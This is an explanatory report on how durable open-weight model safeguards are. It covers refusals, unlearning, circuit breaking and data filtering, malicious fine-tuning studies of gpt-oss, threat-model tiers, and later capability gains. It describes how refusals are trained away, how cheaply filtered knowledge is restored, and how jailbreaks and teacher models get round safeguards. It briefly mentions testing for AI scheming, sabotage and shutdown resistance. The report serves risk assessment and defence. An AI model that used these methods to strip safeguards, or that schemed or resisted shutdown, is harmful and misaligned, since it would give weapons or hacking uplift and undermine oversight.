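Jain and colleagues, whom O'Brien and colleagues quote, offer a reason refusals are so easy to undo. They describe what a model typically learns from fine-tuning as a "wrapper" on top of abilities it already has. Further fine-tuning on relatively few examples can get past the wrapper and bring those abilities back.

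Researchers often measure the durability of a safeguard in fine-tuning steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples and the training software slightly adjusts its weights. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, conclude from earlier studies that a few hundred steps, with negligible computing power, can undo safeguards that developers add after the main training, including refusals and attempts to erase knowledge.

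Attackers often don't need to retrain the model to get past its safeguards. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's built-in safeguards were brittle under adversarial testing that covered cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In the government tests of Kimi K3, the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. In the average run, K3 lacked the skill to complete an attack, so a more skilled successor with the same safeguards would be more dangerous.

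Ordinary users can also weaken refusals by accident. O'Brien and colleagues cite several studies in which harmless fine-tuning undid a model's safeguards. A firm that trains a downloaded model on its own customer records could make it less cautious about dangerous requests, so the firm would need to test the model's safety again after training.

Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that some people currently lack the skill to fine-tune a language model. Refusals may stop such a person if they ask plainly and give up when the model declines, but not if they look for a published jailbreak or an altered copy of the model.

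### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning methods try to suppress the dangerous knowledge itself after a model has acquired it. Circuit breaking, one of the strongest, acts on the model's activations, the internal values it computes as it processes text. The developer trains the model on both harmless and dangerous text. The training keeps the activations for harmless text close to what they were before and pushes those for dangerous text in an unrelated direction, to try to scramble the information the model would need for a useful answer.

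Tamper-resistant training prepares the model for an attack by simulating one. In latent adversarial training, the developer disturbs the model's activations in ways that bring out the unwanted behaviour, then trains it to behave well anyway. O'Brien and colleagues combined this with circuit breaking. They left out a related method, TAR, because it needs a lot of computing power and is delicate to run. Earlier studies had also found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and other abilities.

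Researchers measure how long such a safeguard lasts by fine-tuning the protected model on the subject it was supposed to forget. They test the model's knowledge at intervals and compare the results with those of a similar model that never had the safeguard. If the knowledge returns after a small amount of training, the safeguard had probably hidden it without removing it.

Fine-tuning on unrelated text gives even clearer evidence that circuit breaking leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on general Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working and the models' knowledge of dangerous biology came back, though they could hardly have learned it from those articles. Someone adapting an open model for an ordinary purpose could therefore remove this safeguard by accident, just as they could remove refusals.

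### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained some models on the full dataset and others on filtered versions.

The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, which were fewer than 10% of the total. In the stricter version of the experiment, the researchers discarded all flagged documents. In the milder version, a small AI classifier reviewed them during the last phase of training and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

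The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. The original questions were easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46%. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder test in which the model could not compare the options. On the harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance, with no apparent decline in their general abilities.

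The researchers then attacked the safeguard by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the excluded subjects, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected only by circuit breaking and similar methods. Training on Wikipedia articles did not restore the missing biology knowledge, which suggests that the filter had prevented the models from learning it instead of hiding it.

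O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Someone who can run a hundred steps already has the equipment and skill to run a few thousand more at little extra cost. Maiwald and colleagues treat the full attack as enough to restore the lost performance and estimate that it would take less than $100 of computing.

That estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable training data. O'Brien and colleagues think getting this data could be the main bottleneck. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to assemble good material. Dangerous information may be harder to collect than the fairly harmless substitute material in WMDP. But researchers do not yet know how good the data has to be for an attack to work, so the cost could be much lower.

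O'Brien and colleagues also tested what happens when a user supplies the missing information in a prompt. They paired each of 1,000 questions with a scientific abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models answered well, but models with circuit breaking often failed even when given the abstract, so the two safeguards complement each other. No model in the study withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the documents.

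Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and found they were not consistently harder to corrupt through fine-tuning. They suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while tendencies such as complying with harmful requests don't depend on precise knowledge. If they are right, filtering would probably do little to reduce a model's tendency to resist shutdown.

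### When the missing data is public

Filtering is harder to rely on for specialised biology models, because an attacker can download much of the excluded data. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on genetic sequences. To reduce the risk of misuse, its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the version with 7 billion parameters could recover the excluded knowledge.

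They first measured how well the model predicted the sequences of viruses that infect humans. They fine-tuned it on most species in a genus and tested it on one they had held back. After 50 training steps, which took less than an hour on a single high-end chip, the model predicted the held-back species about as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training.

Progress was much slower when a whole genus was held back and the model was trained on other members of the same family. In one family, 1,000 steps improved the measure by only about 20%, and in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. For this ability, the filter's durability depended on whether an attacker could get data on close relatives of the target virus.

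Wei and colleagues also tested how well Evo 2 could predict the effects of mutations by measuring the correlation between its predictions and laboratory results, where 1 would be a perfect match. After about 29 hours of computing on one chip, the average correlation rose from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the score of a protein model trained without a filter.

The researchers got almost the same result without fine-tuning by fitting a linear probe, a simple statistical tool, to the model's activations. The probe reached a correlation of 0.159. Evo 2 had therefore learned some relevant information from the sequences left in its training data, even though its ordinary output barely showed it. A developer that tested only the output would have overestimated how well the filter worked.

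None of this made Evo 2 an effective tool for designing weapons. A correlation of 0.16 is weak, and Wei and colleagues say the model's abilities are still limited and "not readily exploitable for malicious purposes". Their results are more useful for judging how long the same safeguard would last in a stronger model.

Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each both with and without viral proteins in the training data. This let them measure how much ability was lost by filtering out viral proteins and when fine-tuning had restored it. Filtering removed more ability on viral proteins from larger models and left performance on other proteins largely unchanged.

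Even the largest filtered model needed at most about $80 of computing to match the unfiltered version. At every size, recovery took no more than 1.4 billion tokens of further training, less than half a percent of the 315 billion in the original run. The $80 figure excludes the cost of finding the data, an omission the researchers consider reasonable because most relevant protein data is public.

The computing needed to restore a model did rise steeply with its size. The model with 650 million parameters took roughly ten times as much as the one with 150 million, and the largest took three to six times as much again. Maiwald and colleagues think the computing required could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. They tested only one family of models and trained each version once, so it is too early for a developer to rely on that trend.

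Low recovery costs also weaken the objection that filtering hinders legitimate research. A filter that limits a model's understanding of viruses makes it less useful to a vaccine researcher, but if recovery costs $80, the researcher can restore the missing ability too. The more a filter hinders attackers, the more it will probably hinder legitimate users who work on the same subject.

Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access either to the models or to the data needed to retrain them. Controlling data could help because their models needed examples from a virus family to perform well on it, which fits what Wei and colleagues found about missing genera. It would do little about sequences already public, but it could make new data harder to use for retraining.

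Some developers may not have to choose between a safer model and a more useful one. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training method that confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the network. The developer can then remove that part before publishing the weights and keep the complete version for trusted users. The developer would still have to test how easily someone could train the missing knowledge back into the published version.

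### Moonshot's filter for hacking

Moonshot also filtered the training data for a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from its training text and from the exercises it used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It kept the model's general coding skills.

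Constantin reported the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but they prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The remaining improvement probably came from Moonshot's work on the model's other skills. In its announcement on the Kimi website, Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more post-training across hundreds of areas. Finding and exploiting a flaw depends heavily on reading and writing code, which Moonshot wanted the model to do well. A skill that overlaps with useful work is harder to filter out than a body of specialised facts.

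Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". In its own test, K3.1 Pro was better at hacking than DeepSeek's model before the cuts and worse after them. If an attacker restored even half of what the cuts removed, K3.1 Pro would be level with DeepSeek's model.

The 90.5% score may therefore be more useful than the 81% for a release decision. It shows what nearly the same model can do when its training includes the filtered-out material, which gives a rough idea of what a well-equipped attacker could recover. The lower score is a better guide to what people can do with the model as published. A developer that relied on it alone would be assuming that the filter is permanent.

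### How much credit each safeguard deserves

Under a remaining-barriers test, a developer could give these safeguards the following credit for downloaded copies.

| Safeguard | Whom it can still hold back | How long it can count |
|---|---|---|
| The host's filters, monitoring and bans | Nobody who runs an unguarded copy | No time at all |
| The host's limits on tools | Nobody who can connect the tool themselves | No time at all |
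| Refusals | People who use the original version and make no effort to get around them | Until those people find a jailbreak or an altered copy |
| Unlearning and circuit breaking | People who do not fine-tune the model | Until someone fine-tunes it, perhaps for a harmless purpose, and shares the result |
| Filtering, when the missing data is public | People who cannot fine-tune the model or supply the data in a prompt | Until someone shares a restored copy, which may take only hours of computing to make |
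| Filtering, when the missing data is scarce | People who lack the data and the expertise to assemble it | Until someone shares the data or a restored copy |

Most of these limits depend on an event that the developer cannot prevent or schedule, so stating the condition would be more honest than claiming that a filter will last, say, two years. The developer could write that it counts the filter as a barrier to individuals without biological training for as long as no restored copy of the model is public. Readers could then check whether the condition still held.

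How much credit a filter deserves also depends on who is in the threat model. A state laboratory may already have the missing data, so a filter would barely slow it down. But the laboratory would have little reason to publish a restored model, so the filter could go on hindering less capable attackers. A hobbyist who restored the model and uploaded it for everyone would do more to undermine the filter, even without intending harm.

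Developers can combine safeguards, as O'Brien and colleagues did, but they should not estimate the total protection as if each layer failed independently. An attacker who fine-tunes a model can remove its refusals and weaken its unlearning in the same run, and can teach it the missing material if they have the data. Combining safeguards mostly helps against people who use the model unchanged.

Someone who favours counting present barriers could reply that this undervalues filtering, because many attackers will never assemble a specialist dataset and a restored copy may not appear for years. Those are good reasons to filter, but they justify publishing the weights only if the developer could accept the consequences of a restored copy or the filter is likely to hold until other defences are ready. A year's delay could be valuable if suppliers used it to improve their screening or software maintainers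 used it to fix flaws, but the developer would have to give reasons to expect this.

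## Estimating what fine-tuning can add before release

Before publishing any weights, a developer can estimate how dangerous its model could become by fine-tuning a private copy on dangerous tasks and measuring the result. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, called this malicious fine-tuning and tried it on gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI, where they worked, used their results when deciding to release the model in August 2025.

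Fine-tuning can make a model more likely to help with dangerous tasks, and also better at them. Test scores can mix up these two effects because a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer. On an OpenAI test made up of long questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. After its refusals were trained away, it scored 62.5% without any added biology training. These scores come from Papernotes' online summary of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which lists the numbers behind the study's charts.

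A jump like that measures the capability that refusals had masked. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, and found that the gap in dangerous capability between the original and modified versions widened with model size. A developer therefore has to remove refusals before it can tell how much capability further training adds.

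### The attacker OpenAI imagined

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI fine-tuned the model in biology and cybersecurity because it saw a plausible chance that an attacker could raise the model's capabilities in those areas to OpenAI's High threshold. OpenAI had already argued that tests of open weights should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model".

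Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with machine-learning skill, good software for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They assumed the attacker could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They used the training system OpenAI uses for its reasoning models to find out what such an attacker might achieve.

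The researchers gave their attacker a generous budget. OpenAI needed 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips to train gpt-oss-120b. At an assumed $2 an hour, that comes to about $4 million, which is within the range the attacker could spend on fine-tuning alone.

### What the biology training added

The researchers began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought its refusal rate close to zero without lowering its scores on general science questions. They then trained it on biology with a web browser, because OpenAI had found earlier that browsing raised scores on tests of biological risk. The model learned to reason, search, read the results and reason again.

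The training material included public sets of biology questions, browsing tasks from OpenAI's Deep Research product, and questions about hands-on knowledge that OpenAI developed with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience with dangerous biological agents. In early experiments, gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The researchers therefore had o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, insert errors into procedures from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them.

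Four main tests measured the results. Gryphon Free Response is the set of long questions on which the released model scored zero. The tacit knowledge test has multiple-choice questions whose answers people usually learn from colleagues or at the bench. ProtocolQA contains 108 questions about errors in published laboratory procedures. TroubleshootingBench is similar but uses 52 procedures that scientists wrote down from their own work and that nobody can look up online.

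| Test (scores in %) | gpt-oss-120b as released | Refusals removed | With web browsing | With biology training too | o3, refusals removed, with browsing | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | 0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 | About 20 |
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 63 (80th percentile), 80 (consensus) |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 42 (median), 54 (consensus) |
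| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 36.4 (80th percentile) |

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The extra biology training added 0.3 to 4.6 points, and some tests have margins of error several points wide. On the two tests of laboratory troubleshooting, even the fully trained model scored well below the experts.

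It also scored below o3 on all four tests in these figures. In the text of the study, it is one point ahead of o3 on tacit knowledge, but in the model card o3 ranks first. The two were very close on that test, and o3 was clearly better at troubleshooting.

The comparison with o3 was less clear on four other tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates biological risks. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3. In the scores Papernotes lists, it was ahead on knowledge of human pathogens (53.6% to 49.0%) and slightly ahead on molecular biology, but behind on questions that need rare expertise (47.9% to 54.8%). SecureBio judged that the model was less reliable than o3 overall and that its answers had less depth.

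The researchers also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They used jailbreaks to get past those models' refusals but did not fine-tune them or give them a browser. At least one of the three came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss on most tests. The main exception was TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss scored 25.7% and none of the others reached 19%. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk without substantially advancing what open models could do. They accept that the comparison underestimates what an attacker could get from the other models by fine-tuning them too.

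OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either area. The comparison with o3 supported that conclusion because OpenAI had already placed o3 below High. But in July 2025 OpenAI had treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so the fine-tuned gpt-oss was close to a model that was not far below the threshold.

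### Why the hacking training added little

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a program or system to recover a hidden piece of text. The model worked in a terminal with standard hacking tools installed and could browse the web. To stop it from looking up the answers, they used o3 to find websites with published solutions and blocked those sites.

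The final test used professional-level challenges that had been held back from training. Fine-tuning raised gpt-oss's score only slightly, within the margin of error, and left it three points below o3. Another test required the model to combine several steps into a full attack on each of five simulated networks. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of them.

The two changes that had helped most in biology made little difference here. The original model never refused these exercises, so there was no hidden ability to uncover. The browser also added little, since the model did not try to browse in 74% of attempts and found something helpful in only 4%. Most failures came from poor general working habits, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or giving up on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on long tasks before release, so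 a few hundred more exercises did not fix these habits.

Wallace and colleagues also trained the model on successful solutions by a forerunner of o3, and had it choose the best of several possible next steps. None of the methods added more than four points. Repeated attempts were more promising. The researchers extrapolated from their results that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 tries at each. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computer could tolerate that many failures, but someone trying to break into a live system unnoticed probably could not.

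These scores describe a model from 2025, and open models have become much better at hacking since then. In the 2026 government tests, Kimi K3 got about halfway through a simulated network attack on average. The tests are not directly comparable, but a developer could not cite OpenAI's result as evidence that fine-tuning generally adds little to hacking skill, because a stronger model with better working habits might learn more from the same exercises.

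### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

In October 2025, METR published an account of its part. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the account. METR says this did not change its conclusions, although it did remove a reference to differences between a draft of the study and the published version.

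The review was narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that its staff could carry out within 14 business days using data they could obtain. METR saw an early draft of the study, a description of the training data, and transcripts from tests of o4-mini, another OpenAI model that the researchers had fine-tuned in the same way. It did not assess whether OpenAI should release gpt-oss.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, because o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests OpenAI was then using. If a model also passed this one, OpenAI would have much less reason to rate it below High. An earlier version of the test had overstated how well models performed, so OpenAI corrected it and retested every model. In response to another recommendation, OpenAI added the training on procedures with deliberate errors. It also described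 its imagined attacker more clearly and separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of skill.

By METR's count, OpenAI fully carried out five of the six urgent recommendations and eight of the 17 overall. It only partly met the sixth urgent one, which asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI said it had set and recorded biology thresholds internally before testing, but it did not share them with METR or explain how it chose them. Outsiders can therefore see that the fine-tuned model scored 28.2% on ProtocolQA, but they don't know what score would have stopped the release.

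OpenAI also declined some suggestions that might have raised the scores. One reviewer wanted every test to let the model make several attempts at each task and pick the best. OpenAI had tried this in part of its cybersecurity work and expected little gain from rerunning all the tests this way. That may well have been right for gpt-oss, but nobody tried the method in every test.

### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

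In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab released the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three kinds of testing: in-house evaluations, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the models' worst-case capabilities.

The internal evaluations covered weapons and hacking, many other kinds of misuse, and harmful requests made through text, images and sound in 17 languages. In each area, the models performed similarly to other open-weight models. Among the outside testers, FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous skills in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users.

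Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes a fine-tuning study that used "refusal-suppressed variants" of Inkling to estimate "latent capability with safeguards removed". This corresponds to the first stage of OpenAI's work, which made gpt-oss willing to answer. Thinking Machines Lab does not describe a second stage that trained Inkling to be better at biology or hacking. Its study can reveal skills that Inkling already had, but it is much weaker evidence about skills that an attacker could add.

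Thinking Machines Lab concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed. It assessed the risk by comparison because neither Inkling nor Inkling-Small was among the most capable models. It also recognised that matching existing models did not by itself make a release safe, and considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful skills easier to use. Its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) describes the same method and reaches the same conclusion for the smaller model.

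OpenAI's results offer some support for the simpler approach, since removing refusals and adding a browser accounted for most of the gains in biology. But those results come from one model in 2025, and OpenAI had to do the extra training to learn how little it added. The Inkling model cards give no scores for the altered versions. The published Inkling resisted 78% of adversarial requests on a safety test called FORTRESS, but that test measures the refusals an attacker would remove.

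Thinking Machines Lab also runs Tinker, a service that lets customers fine-tune models without downloading them. The lab suggests offering this kind of monitored access before publishing weights. A developer could then learn what other people's training adds to a model, including training that uses methods its own testers had not thought of. Attackers who expected to be watched would probably wait for the weights, so the developer would mostly learn from customers with legitimate aims.

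### How the attacker's resources set the result

The same model can score higher or lower depending on which attacker the developer assumes. Zhang divides each of his six attributes into tiers so that developers can state this assumption before they test. For technical skill, the lowest tier covers people who can only write prompts. People in higher tiers can run their own copy of a model, build software around it, retrain its weights or invent new methods. Testers would use jailbreaks to represent the lowest tier, but would need to fine-tune the model to represent someone who can retrain it.

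Zhang's financial tiers show how unusual OpenAI's imagined attacker was. The amounts are in 2026 dollars.

| Budget | A past attack or operation at this level | What it could buy in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | The stabbing of a British MP in 2010, at about $75 | A subscription to a leading chatbot |
| $1,000 to $50,000 | The attempted bombing of German trains in 2006 | Heavy use of a hosted model |
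| $50,000 to $1 million | The September 11 attacks, at about $900,000 | A set of chips for fine-tuning an open model |
| $1 million to $10 million | Ransomware campaigns by the Conti group | Malicious fine-tuning on the scale of OpenAI's study |
| Over $10 million | Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme, at about $69 million | Training a leading model from scratch |

Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, according to research that Zhang cites. OpenAI assumed its attacker had at least $1 million, 20 times that amount. Someone who thinks release tests are already too cautious could reasonably argue that if a model stays below the threshold when an attacker has that much money and OpenAI's training software, it should be even safer with a typical terrorist.

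This argument overlooks attackers who download a model that somebody else has retrained. One of Zhang's example attackers, a microbiology graduate student with less than $1,000 and limited AI experience, could use such a model without being able to repeat OpenAI's training. For open weights, a developer should ask what the most capable person likely to share a modified version could achieve, and then what a less capable person could do with that version.

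OpenAI's study partly reflects this division of labour. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns help for novices, but Wallace and colleagues point out that a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of their training data. In effect, they assumed that an expert team would prepare the model for a novice, but they limited that team's resources. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains gpt-oss for its own research and publishes the new weights for others to build on. OpenAI treated this case as outside its threat model, so METR did not review it. The start-up would need no harmful intent, and it might have much better biological data than OpenAI's researchers did.

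Data can matter as much as money. OpenAI's training set covered cryptography exercises well but had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. A criminal group or an intelligence agency might have a collection of such flaws. An attacker with more money can also run a model for longer. Zhang cites research by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when testers let them generate more text. The institute concluded that earlier tests with tighter limits had underestimated what attackers could do.

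These choices make it hard to compare developers' results. OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab both reported little or no added risk, but OpenAI assumed an attacker who could spend millions teaching the model new skills, while Thinking Machines Lab gave no budget and described only the removal of refusals. Zhang found in April 2026 that major open-weight developers such as MiniMax and DeepSeek had largely not published descriptions of the attackers they had in mind.

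### Whether the result is an upper bound

A test score is direct evidence only of the minimum a model can do. If a fine-tuned model can answer 28% of the questions on ProtocolQA, somebody with better data or tools might get it to answer more. To treat the score as a maximum, a developer has to argue that nobody in its threat model would do better. OpenAI said it had designed its biology tests to measure "upper-bound capabilities", but that its hacking scores "likely represent lower bounds", because better scaffolds or elicitation could raise them substantially.

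The argument that the estimate was a maximum was strongest for training methods, because few attackers in August 2025 could have matched OpenAI's reinforcement learning system. It was weaker for tools, because Wallace and colleagues used simple scaffolds and knew of earlier studies in which scaffolds that split the work among several AI agents had performed better. They also list specialist software and combining several models as ways an attacker might do better.

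An attacker might also gain by restoring the dangerous material that OpenAI filtered out of the original training data. The researchers did not try this, but they had some evidence that it would not bring quick results. OpenAI also roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, and the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which was trained on the full amount. But halving a dataset is different from removing its most dangerous documents, so this comparison does not settle how much an attacker could gain by putting those documents back.

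More training does not always produce a more dangerous model. On SecureBio's virology test, gpt-oss scored 42.2% with only its refusals removed and 36.4% after the full biology training. The test has 101 questions, so the drop is about six answers and could be chance. Still, a developer estimating the worst case should use the highest score that any version reached on each test.

Any estimated maximum also holds only for the date of the test. Malicious fine-tuning removes the model's refusals, as a remaining-barriers test requires, but the result depends on the training methods, scaffolds and prices available to the testers at the time. The hardware an attacker needs can also change quickly. The compressed version of Inkling requires at least four of Nvidia's B300 chips. Fifteen days after releasing it, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling-Small, which can run on one and scored higher than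 Inkling on several coding and science tests.

OpenAI's generous assumptions allow for some of this change. An attacker with $50,000 could not have repeated its training in 2025, so the result would remain a reasonable guide to what such an attacker could do until the cost fell a long way. But the assumptions allow only for cheaper access to methods OpenAI already had, not for better methods. Wallace and colleagues expected progress to continue, and warned that if AI kept improving at a similar pace, even small open models might eventually reach High.

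How long the result stays valid also depends on how far the model was from the threshold. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was about 26 points below the expert consensus on ProtocolQA but about four points below it on tacit knowledge. A modest improvement in tools could close the smaller gap, while the larger one might last for years. OpenAI has not said which gap would decide the rating, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model was from the threshold.

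Repeating the study could show how quickly such estimates become outdated. The weights of gpt-oss-120b are public, so a well-funded laboratory could fine-tune the same model with the methods and tools of late 2026 and run the same tests. Any increase over the 2025 scores would show how much OpenAI's estimate had left out, and other developers could use that measurement as a starting point for their own safety margins.

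## How a released model can become more dangerous over time

Downloaded weights do not change on their own, but people can later retrain the model with methods that did not exist when it was released, connect it to better software, or let it work longer on each problem. A test before release, such as the one Wallace and colleagues ran on gpt-oss, can include only the methods available at the time.

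*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training, and estimated how much more computation the main training would have needed to produce the same improvement. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one, while the fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% of the original training. These estimates are rough because they rely on results reported by other researchers, who may have chosen tests that suited their methods. They also predate reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

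### Llama 3.1 405B before and after reasoning training

Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, its largest Llama 3 model, in July 2024, before methods for training open reasoning models were widely available. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and described its training. By April, Nvidia had used R1's outputs to turn the Llama model into a reasoning model called LN-Ultra. *Llama-Nemotron* (Bercovich, Levy and colleagues, 2025) compared the two versions on doctoral-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and a US mathematics competition for strong school students (AIME).

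| Test (scores in %) | Llama 3.1 405B | After fine-tuning | LN-Ultra, after reinforcement learning too | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 43.4 | 66.4 | 76.0 | 71.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 74.6 | 80.8 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 60.4 | 72.5 | 70.0 |

Nvidia first compressed the model from 405 billion parameters to 253 billion, then trained it on 153 billion tokens to recover the performance lost in compression and improve it further. Next it fine-tuned the model on a large collection of examples, almost 4 million of which included step-by-step reasoning, mostly written by R1. It then used reinforcement learning on science and mathematics questions with known answers, and finished with a short stage of training to make the model follow instructions and give answers people preferred.

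The reinforcement learning alone took about 140,000 hours on H100 chips. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier for OpenAI's training, that comes to $280,000. A small group could hardly have afforded the whole project, but it did not need to, because Nvidia published the new weights along with the training data and code.

These tests show how far a model's problem-solving can improve within nine months of release, though they do not measure dangerous skills. An assessor who fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B with the best public methods of July 2024 would probably have missed most of the improvement.

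### Better recipes and stronger teachers

Other researchers soon showed that much less effort could also work. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on just 1,000 questions, each with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s and raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 8 of 30 problems (26.7%) to 15 (50%). *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the cost at a few tens of dollars.

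That price doesn't include the work of choosing the examples. The researchers began with 59,000 questions and selected them for quality, difficulty and variety. When they relied on only one of these criteria, the AIME score was around 30% lower on average. But they published their data and code, so a small group could repeat the training without repeating the selection.

Refusals would do little to stop someone from using a hosted model as a teacher in this way. Most of the 1,000 questions put to Gemini were harmless mathematics problems that gave no grounds for refusal. An attacker could train an open model on such answers to improve its general reasoning, then ask it the dangerous questions.

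In 2023 Davidson and colleagues noted that this method could not improve the largest models, because it needs a stronger model as the teacher. For a published model, that limit lasts only until a stronger model appears. R1 came out six months after Llama 3.1 405B. Fine-tuning then brought the Llama model close to R1's level, and reinforcement learning took it past R1 on all three tests in the table.

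A thousand examples may not be enough for skills closer to hacking. Bercovich and colleagues found that coding performance kept improving as they increased the number of examples from 25,000 to 736,000, with no sign of levelling off. But small groups now have more material to work with. Nvidia has published its reinforcement learning software and a large collection of training environments, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), and newer data for training reasoning and agent skills, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it was reasonable to assume that few attackers could match its training system, but these releases weaken that assumption.

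### Scaffolds and specialist tools

People can also improve a model's results without changing its weights. *Hermes* (2024) describes a scaffold for managing telecoms networks, tested on two tasks, controlling transmission power and saving energy. With a prompt to reason step by step, Llama 3.1 405B succeeded 5% of the time, averaged over 20 runs. With the full scaffold, it succeeded 45% of the time. The designers had written the prompts to suit GPT-4o, which reached 82.5%, so prompts written for Llama might have raised its score further.

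A small group that understood the task well could build a scaffold like this, because it would not have to train anything. Teaching a model to use tools takes a little training. Davidson and colleagues give the example of Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much computation as the model's original training. Toolformer then beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train.

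Tools often improve a model only at narrow tasks. A calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic. A narrow improvement may still be enough for an attacker who needs one particular skill. Davidson and colleagues also cite a system that connected a model to robotic equipment for making chemicals, and warn that further improvements of this kind could eventually help someone manufacture weapons.

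### More computation per question

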